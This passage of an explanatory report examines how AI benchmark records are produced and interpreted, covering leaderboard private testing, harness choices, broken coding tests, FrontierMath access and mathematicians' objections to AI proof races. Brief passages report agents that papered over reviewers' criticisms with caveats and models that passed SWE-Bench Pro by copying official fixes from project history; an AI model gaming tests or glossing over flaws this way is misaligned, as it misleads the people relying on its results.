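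Training on other subjects also seems to help mathematics more than training on mathematics helps other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model improved at mathematics after training on any one of four kinds of problem, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly after training on logic and puzzles. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models fine-tuned on mathematics did badly at coding, and vice versa, though some of them had not learned ordinary language first.

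The experiment closest to olympiad training used proofs from textbooks. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains on some tasks outside mathematics but not others. It suggests that writing valid proofs is poor practice for following a set procedure with many detailed requirements. Any valid proof of a theorem is acceptable, whereas an accounts clerk, for example, has to fill in a form the way the company wants.

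Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models, and trained them on mathematics alone. A frontier developer trains on many subjects at once and can add instruction-following data if that ability starts to decline. The useful question for such a company is what it would gain by shifting a small share of its resources from mathematics to something else, and nobody outside the company can answer that.

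### Why do the same models lead on most benchmarks?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

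Because the rankings are so similar, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one number for each model, its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and then looks for the values that best predict the actual scores. The predicted score is roughly:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

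Here a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model 2 points above that difficulty should score 88%.

A model's mathematics and coding scores can rise together even if training on mathematics does not improve coding. Suppose a developer releases a new model every year, each trained on twice as much mathematics and twice as much code as the last. Scores in both subjects would rise every year, even if the mathematics had no effect on coding. Epoch AI notes that correlations in its own data are higher partly because the data include models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. Testing whether mathematics helps coding requires changing the mathematical training and keeping everything else the same, as Huan and colleagues tried to do.

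Some evidence also suggests that a single capability score leaves out differences between models. After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weak pattern, only just distinguishable from chance, in which models that were unusually good at agentic tasks were unusually bad at vision and mathematics. If this pattern is real, two models with the same overall score can have quite different strengths, and a mathematics record is a poor guide to which one is the better office assistant. Researchers disagree about how many such patterns there are. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one earlier analysis that found three separate abilities and another that found only one.

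### Proofs and ordinary work in 2026

While AI systems were solving famous open problems, other researchers tested them on more ordinary work. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, an agent claiming back an expense must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task, and ask the user about a discrepancy.

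Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an earlier version of the benchmark, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. The agents could usually operate the software and write code. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed new information, guessed instead of asking, or didn't check their work.

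These scores depend heavily on what counts as success. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% when it got credit for each one it passed. An agent that fills in an expense claim correctly but doesn't submit it would get most of the partial credit, but its user would not be reimbursed. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial completion for its largest model, so the best published score had hardly changed in two months. Some later results are not comparable because they cover fewer tasks, such as *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the 82 that can run offline.

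Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work closer to what the developers hope to automate. They took the central questions from two AI papers that were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the paper it wrote as they would a submission to a leading conference.

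The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents that wrote them had reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But they gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research.

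The evidence is only two papers, and the markers knew an AI had written them and had their own views on how to answer the questions. The agents also had far less computing power than OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, but both finished with more than half of their credit unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have been enough for them to succeed.

The proofs that made headlines mostly came from unreleased models, so poor results from Opus 4.8 don't show that those models would fail at ordinary work. GPT-5.6 Sol allows a closer comparison, since it solved all six problems from the 2026 olympiad with one harness. When Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of their two research questions, it made nearly all the same mistakes as Opus 4.8. A model can therefore get a perfect olympiad score and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run or when to abandon an idea. Unlike an olympiad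 contestant, who is given a precise question already known to be solvable, a researcher has to work out what would count as an answer.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 software developers to compare what they produced with different kinds of AI tool, rather than with particular models. Tools that complete a line of code increased coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But MIT Sloan reported that the 180% increase in activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. More new apps reached the app stores, but total app use did not rise.

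Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still have to do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, if the two were equally important and AI effort rose by 180% while human effort stayed the same, output would rise by only about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

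Another possible explanation for the app figures is that people have limited time to use apps, however many there are. The study also doesn't test whether mathematical training helps with coding. It is relevant because even a large gain in a skill closely related to the job can produce a much smaller gain in finished work.

### Did the olympiad methods improve products?

OpenAI and Google both said their olympiad work would be useful elsewhere, but Google's example was a programming contest, which is another headline problem whose answers a computer can check. Neither company's announcement compared a product that used the olympiad methods with the same product without them.

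The best-documented success is the earlier work on high-school mathematics that helped OpenAI build o1. Developers could then use the same training method for coding, because programs can check both code and mathematical answers. A training method invented for mathematics could improve a model's programming even if practising mathematics did not.

This history gives good reason to work on mathematics but less reason to race for a medal, because the useful methods came before OpenAI's two-month push for the olympiad. To show that the push itself improved its products, OpenAI would have to publish what it changed in those months and test a later model with and without those changes.

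*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, provides a partial test of this kind. The model's developers first concentrated on difficult reasoning problems. They then gave their model and one of the Qwen models the same basic training as agents, and theirs did much worse on most agentic tests. The two models differed in many other ways, so this alone doesn't show that the focus on reasoning caused the gap. But most of the gap closed when the developers added examples of tool use to the earlier training. If a race for a mathematics record had delayed collecting those examples, their model would have been a worse agent for longer.

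## How far can milestone claims be trusted when developers are competing?

When a company announces a record score, the number is usually genuine, but the conclusions people draw from it are less reliable. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score shows, at best, how well a model did on one particular set of questions, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. For example, someone who takes a record to mean that one company's model is better than another's is assuming that both companies had the same number of tries, the same knowledge of the questions and the same test conditions, and that neither has kept quiet about its failures. Competition gives companies a reason to violate all of these assumptions.

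### Choosing the best of many tries

In early 2025 many people in the industry judged models by LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where users vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength, π. The chance that model A beats model B is:

π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, it should win 75% of their contests.

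In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million contests among 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once, and that the leaderboard published a score only for the version the company released. To find out which company had trained each unnamed model, they asked the model. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from any academic laboratory between January and March 2025.

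Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200, and luck in the voting moves each copy's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 1220 on average. If the company published only that rating, it would appear to have gained 20 points without improving the model.

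Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the real leaderboard. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates from a simulation that testing 20 versions of a model and publishing the best raises its rating by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten versions. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure as an estimate of the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50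 identical copies would be rated about 14 points too high.

Most of the disagreement is about whether to count the benefit of finding a better model. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in quality, so the gain they report includes that benefit. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, objects that benchmarks are partly meant to help a company find its best model. It adds that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation in quality the simulation assumes.

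The operators are mostly right for a customer who wants to know which model people prefer, because the released model is the better one and new votes gradually remove the effect of luck. But a company that had 27 tries can outrank one that generally makes better models and had only one try. The leaderboard is then a poor guide to which company is ahead, though the press tends to use it as one.

LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, its released model's score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. This addresses scores that are high by luck, but it leaves the discarded scores secret. Willison was disappointed that LMArena had not addressed this secrecy, because the missing scores would help people judge how well companies were building useful models.

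Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that anyone could test as many versions as it had the capacity to handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

Private testing also gives a company more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. These questions are useful because some recur, and about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

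To test how much such data could help, the team trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. On a set of questions taken from the leaderboard, the copy with none beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, while the copy with 70% won 49.9% of the time. The second copy scored slightly lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 65.9% compared with 66.5% for the first. LMArena objected that the experiment used an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so it doesn't show how human voters would have reacted. The experiment does show that a model can get much better at one kind of test without getting better in general, but it doesn't show that any company trained its models this way.

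The timing of releases suggests that companies cared about first place. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and a new Gemini took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues think Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions at the same time, because developing a new model takes much longer than a week.

Meta tested its 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The launch announcement, reproduced by Willison, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which no longer names the company, puts the model in second place. But the version the public could download was different.

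LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. More votes could not have corrected the original rating, because it accurately rated the customized model, which wasn't available to the public.

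In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not said that the entry's results would differ from those of the free model. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

### Seeing the questions in advance

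FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created, with OpenAI's funding, to test the best models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. OpenAI can see the questions and the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI holds back.

In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentioned a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. One reader advised Epoch AI to get this in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI denied using the questions to develop its models, and nobody has shown that it did.

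Even without training on a test, however, a company can benefit from seeing it. If the solutions showed that a fifth of the questions needed a particular branch of number theory, the company could collect more training material on that branch. It could also use the test to choose between two versions of a model. Either would raise the score more than it raised the model's general ability, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never trained on the questions.

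The 50 withheld questions let outsiders check, though not very precisely, whether a developer gained an advantage from seeing the other 250. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 250 questions its developer can see and 60% of the 50 it can't. That 10-point gap could easily be chance, because with so few withheld questions the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 percentage points. The check would reliably detect only a much larger advantage. When the arrangement became controversial in January 2025, Epoch AI was still developing the withheld set and could not yet make even this check.

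Epoch AI has since changed how it pays for such work and who owns it. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported its next benchmark, a collection of unsolved problems announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. No company can see the solutions in advance because nobody knows them, so a computer program checks each proposed answer. According to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, the organisation alone owns this benchmark, and anyone can buy access to the checking programs, though only OpenAI has done so. A buyer can make any number of failed attempts in private, but this matters less than it would on a leaderboard, because a correct solution to an open problem is valuable however many attempts it took.

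### Changing the test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. A model scores well if it finishes in about as few moves as a person would. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published results for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

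The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model must write down any information it will use in later moves. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. The table shows some of the scores and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
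|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored far higher with no separate reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. The run with the best score, 99.9%, also cost less than the one that scored 62.7%.

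OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. This is a bit like making a chess player forget his plan after each move and reconstruct it from brief notes. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

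OpenAI's argument is reasonable because customers use its models with these features switched on. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since it is the only way to compare companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled.

The comparison between models was the misleading part. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits making the same mistake in its launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better than its competitors.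 ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence.

Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication, according to TNW. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Not every change favoured OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up, and one evaluation specialist told Fortune that figures often change in the last hours before a launch. But a shift of nearly ten points in a rival's score is larger than many leads that companies advertise. A company that publishes its competitors' results should at least say which settings it used and explain any later correction.

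The way a test is marked can be as unreliable as the harness. In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a description of a fault in real software and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having experts filter an older set down to 500 problems, and stopped using it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. A programmer who wrote a correct fix but gave the function another name would fail.

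The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems the auditors examined, which they had picked because the model found them hard. Even so, it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Companies were competing over the last few points, which depended partly on luck or on having seen the answers.

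Some models had already seen the test problems, which came from public software projects that developers also use for training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve without such knowledge.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Even the lower count leaves only 531 sound tasks, but a model scoring 80.3% passes about 587, so the top model must have passed at least 56 tasks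 that OpenAI considers broken. It could have passed some of them without cheating, because some of the hidden tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs.

High scores can also come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June, after finding that some models were copying the official fix from a project's stored history. When the firm replaced the test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 in its ranking, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

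OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark, because GPT-5.5 had done much worse on it than on other tests. This doesn't make the audit wrong. The engineers' findings are specific enough for others to check, and Artificial Analysis had independently found a different fault. But a company is more likely to look for faults in a benchmark on which it trails, so the benchmarks it leads may have just as many faults that it hasn't looked for.

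### Old solutions and missing failures

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He withdrew the claim after Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, explained that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

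The mistake is easy to understand. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom started the list in 2023 after finding it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. A model that can find lost solutions could save mathematicians a lot of time, but finding an existing solution is a different ability from solving the problem. An email to Bloom before the announcement would probably have prevented the mistake. Rivalry may have made people at OpenAI less inclined to wait for a reply, though excitement could explain the haste just as well.

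A result can also be new without showing that the latest model has a new ability. One of the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 was a proof that a non-sofic group, an unusual kind of algebraic structure, exists. According to a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 have since proved this too. Knowing that a problem is within reach makes people more willing to try it, and the published proof might have helped. But perhaps the older models could have solved it all along and nobody had asked them.

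OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried for its August results. One account puts the cost, at customer prices, at under $2,000 per solution, while others give about that figure as the total for all ten solutions. Suppose each attempt cost $2,000, successful or not. If OpenAI tried only ten problems, the model succeeded every time. If it tried 200, the success rate was 5% and each solution actually cost $40,000. The proofs would be equally good either way, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for the model would want to know which was true.

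Leaving out failed attempts also distorts comparisons between companies. A company that tries its model on thousands of problems will probably announce more successes than one that tries 50, even if the second company's model is better. Nobody can make a company list the conjectures its model failed to prove, but the approximate total that OpenAI gave for its October 2026 release shows that such disclosure is possible.

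### Tests that are harder to game

The First Proof challenge, which OpenAI entered at short notice in February 2026, was an attempt by mathematicians to choose the problems and rules themselves. Eleven of them contributed ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but never published the solutions, so a model could not have learned the answers in training or found them in an old paper. Everyone had the same ten problems and a week to solve them, which made failures visible. The rules also required the mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

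The first round showed why someone other than the entrant has to check the proofs. Publicly available models tested by the organisers confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review, The Sociable reports. OpenAI said at different times that five or six of its own solutions were probably right, depending on whether it counted problem 2. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Experts in the relevant fields had also worked alongside OpenAI's model, so it was unclear how closely the company had followed the rule about ideas. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki conceded that its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

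The organisers did not formally grade the first round. For the second round, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to mark the work of four AI systems. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one correct solution. Some solutions were flawless, some needed minor revisions and others failed.

Seven out of ten is the combined score of four systems, counting every problem that at least one of them solved. If each system had an independent 30% chance of solving any given problem, the four together would solve between seven and eight on average, while each alone would solve only three. In practice, systems are more likely to fail on the same problems, so the best one probably solved more than three. Readers who want to compare companies need each system's separate score.

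Expert marking is also slow. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist, told Johnson that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself an AI's proof is right. Thirty mathematicians can't meet every time a company releases a model, and the organisers need ten new problems once they publish their solutions.

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark doesn't need human marking because the AI has to prove or disprove each problem in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose the 68 problems, for their difficulty and mathematical interest, from the 652 still open on his website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the benchmark as a more rigorous version of what companies had already been doing informally with Erdős problems.

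Every model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A company therefore can't announce the best of 50 attempts, or spend heavily on one problem and leave the rest out of the total. A complete run costs at most $20,400 per model, which is cheap enough to repeat for each important release.

Five AI systems took the test, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. This is far less impressive than OpenAI's announcements that summer, but it doesn't contradict them. OpenAI had chosen which successes to publish, while Bloom had chosen the benchmark's problems before anyone knew which ones a model could solve. The Navier–Stokes proof also cost about 20,000 times as much, at public prices, as the benchmark allows for one problem.

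Two successes are too few to estimate Astra's success rate precisely. Over many more problems of the same difficulty, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%, so a competitor that solved four problems would not clearly be better.

By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's list of solutions. Most of these solutions came from outside the official runs, so a low score under a tight budget does not mean that the problems are out of reach. The published solutions will eventually enter training data, so later models will need new problems. Epoch AI tracks each model's training data cutoff for this reason, and none of the models it had tested by late October had a cutoff late enough to include any of the solutions.

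### What does a Lean proof certify?

Lean checks only that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. The result doesn't depend on who produced the proof or how much money they have at stake, so Lean is especially useful when people have reasons to exaggerate.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the announced result. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, thezvi cautioned that having Lean proofs did not mean that all ten proved what they were supposed to. The risk of a mismatch is greater when the same company writes the statement, proves it and announces the result. FrontierMath Erdős reduces this risk by fixing the formal statements before any model starts work.

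Statements fixed in advance can still contain mistakes, and a test that accepts disproofs rewards a model for finding them. If a benchmark included the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, a model could get the point by disproving it, and would keep the point until someone read the solution and noticed the error.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. If GPT-5 had translated one of the old papers it found in October 2025 into Lean, the code could have passed every check. A valid proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used or whether a mathematician suggested the main idea. Developers could disclose much of this by publishing a complete record of the attempt alongside the proof, as Epoch AI does for some solutions from its own runs.

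Credit is harder to establish, because even a complete record of what a model wrote while working on a problem may not show which papers in its training data gave it the method. In the dispute over Navier–Stokes, for example, checking the Lean code could not settle how much OpenAI owed to other people's work. To determine that, mathematicians have to compare the papers and ask the people involved what they knew and when.

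## What does the competition do to mathematics?

Some mathematicians objected to the race before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and the announcement brought thousands more into the argument. The critics have three main complaints: companies announce results without crediting the work behind them, mathematicians become afraid to share unfinished ideas, and companies start to decide which questions get attention. The evidence is stronger for the first complaint than for the other two. All three problems could also arise without rivalry, simply because models have become good at mathematics.

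### What did the two declarations ask for?

In June 2026 a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands. They wrote that a proof should help people understand why a result is true, that its authors should take responsibility for it, and that nobody should need a company's private technology to follow it. They objected to companies announcing results in blog posts and press releases "on market timelines", often without a paper that experts could assess. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the 16, told AFP that the main companies were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment (Geo News, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

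The group addressed most of its requests to other mathematicians, asking them to disclose their use of AI, try to find and credit the sources of a result, and say in the paper when they can't find them. It asked professional bodies to insist on peer review and support laboratories independent of industry. It asked governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. It asked companies that collaborate with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other and to let employees speak openly about company policy.

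The group did not ask companies to avoid open problems, and it left mathematicians to decide for themselves whether to use AI. It also acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions, so it could only try to persuade the companies. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao published a letter that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had signed (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They wrote that companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably meant that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify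 these ideas until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that AI would produce answers faster than people could do this work.

The letter contains almost no specific requests. The medallists wanted mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently, but did not say whether companies should stop, wait or publish differently. They accepted that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September.

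Tao's signature was especially significant because he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao now thought companies were increasingly focused on racing to build powerful autonomous AI, whatever its value to society.

### Do companies credit earlier work?

AI can fail to give credit even when nobody is being dishonest. A model may combine ideas from several papers without citing them, and the person who wrote the prompt may not know the papers exist. A company can search the literature before it publishes, but this takes time, so competition could make this weakness of the models worse.

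One complaint was about the ten results OpenAI published in August. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Dresden University of Technology, said that he and Gabor Kun had discussed with ChatGPT an unusual approach to one of the problems, and that OpenAI's model then used the same approach. Thom suspected OpenAI of stealing his results, according to *The AI maths crisis* (Datta, 2026).

The similarity alone can't show whether the model learned from the pair's conversations, found the approach in published work, or came up with it independently. OpenAI could narrow this down by disclosing whether those conversations were in its training data. Datta quotes the company's reply about Navier–Stokes but no answer to this complaint.

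Thom does not oppose AI in mathematics. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue in *AI and Mathematical Research* that bans would not permanently stop its use and might lead people to hide it. They want AI services to protect unpublished research by default, and they want a rule against exploiting privileged access to other people's work. Such a rule would help a mathematician in Thom's position only if someone outside the company could check that the company was following it.

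The papers OpenAI published in October had weaknesses. The company partly acknowledged them and promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have put it "straight into the bin" as a journal editor.

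Even the Navier–Stokes paper may not explain the proof that the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the paper and its Lean code did not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, nobody has formally verified the paper's argument, and mathematicians could spend months learning it.

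Haste probably contributed to this, since OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result three days after its agents finished. But OpenAI had several weeks to prepare the October papers, and some were still unreadable. The number of papers may have been a bigger problem than haste, because writing good introductions and finding the right references for 722 papers would take a lot of expert time.

### Are mathematicians sharing less?

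Mathematicians often talk about ideas long before they have a proof. Suppose one of them expects to need six months to turn an idea into a theorem. If she describes it at a seminar, someone in the audience may see how to finish it and offer to work with her. But if a listener can use a powerful model to prove it within days, she may prefer not to share it.

Mathematicians may hesitate to use the models. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech television report, says that Tristan Buckmaster, whose work overlapped with OpenAI's, thought it still unclear whether mathematicians who use such models might unknowingly help the AI reach a solution before they do. Public collaborations could suffer too. Silicon Reckoner's *this years nasem meeting*, a post on a blog critical of AI in mathematics, quotes a worst-case scenario in which AI agents from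 rival companies quickly finish any open project, leaving people nothing to contribute.

So far the evidence is mostly about what mathematicians fear. Some rushed to publish before OpenAI's October release, but they were disclosing work sooner, not hiding it. The same fear could make people publish finished results faster and keep unfinished ideas to themselves for longer. Comparing how often mathematicians gave talks on unfinished work, or contributed to public online projects, before and after September 2026 could test this.

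Secrecy by the companies is better documented. In September OpenAI said its model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not name them. A doctoral student in the third year of her thesis could not tell whether OpenAI already had a proof of the theorem she was working on. She could have found out from a list of the problems, even if the proofs had not been ready.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a partial solution to another Millennium problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern physics, makes mathematical sense. The company said its model had proved that the theory exists, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

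Checking a proof before releasing it is sensible, and mathematicians had asked for more care, but OpenAI could have waited for the committee before announcing anything. By announcing first, it got the publicity while other experts had no way to judge the claim. Rivalry plausibly explains why it didn't wait, because a company that stays silent during a long review risks another company announcing the same result.

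### Who decides which questions matter?

Alper and colleagues worry that mathematicians will choose questions because AI can answer them, not because experts think they are important. Hiring and funding could encourage this. If one young researcher publishes ten AI-assisted theorems while another spends the same time developing a theory, a committee that counts papers will prefer the first.

AI's early successes in mathematics were biased towards counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, discussed this pattern among many of the best-known breakthroughs in August. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine could disprove it by trying numbers until it found one exception, but a proof would have to cover infinitely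 many numbers. Companies that mainly wanted quick successes would therefore do well to pick conjectures that are probably false. By November, however, companies had announced proofs of many general statements, including the Riemann hypothesis, so this bias may have been temporary.

OpenAI also worked on less famous problems, and its October results covered hundreds of questions in fields ranging from algebra and logic to theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had asked these questions themselves, which is a reply to the complaint that they "did not ask for this work to be done". But a supervisor may save an open problem for a student who would learn a lot from solving it. According to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, an essay by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, AI can now solve many problems that would once have made a doctoral thesis. Students could still learn from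 solving them, but a doctorate normally requires a new result.

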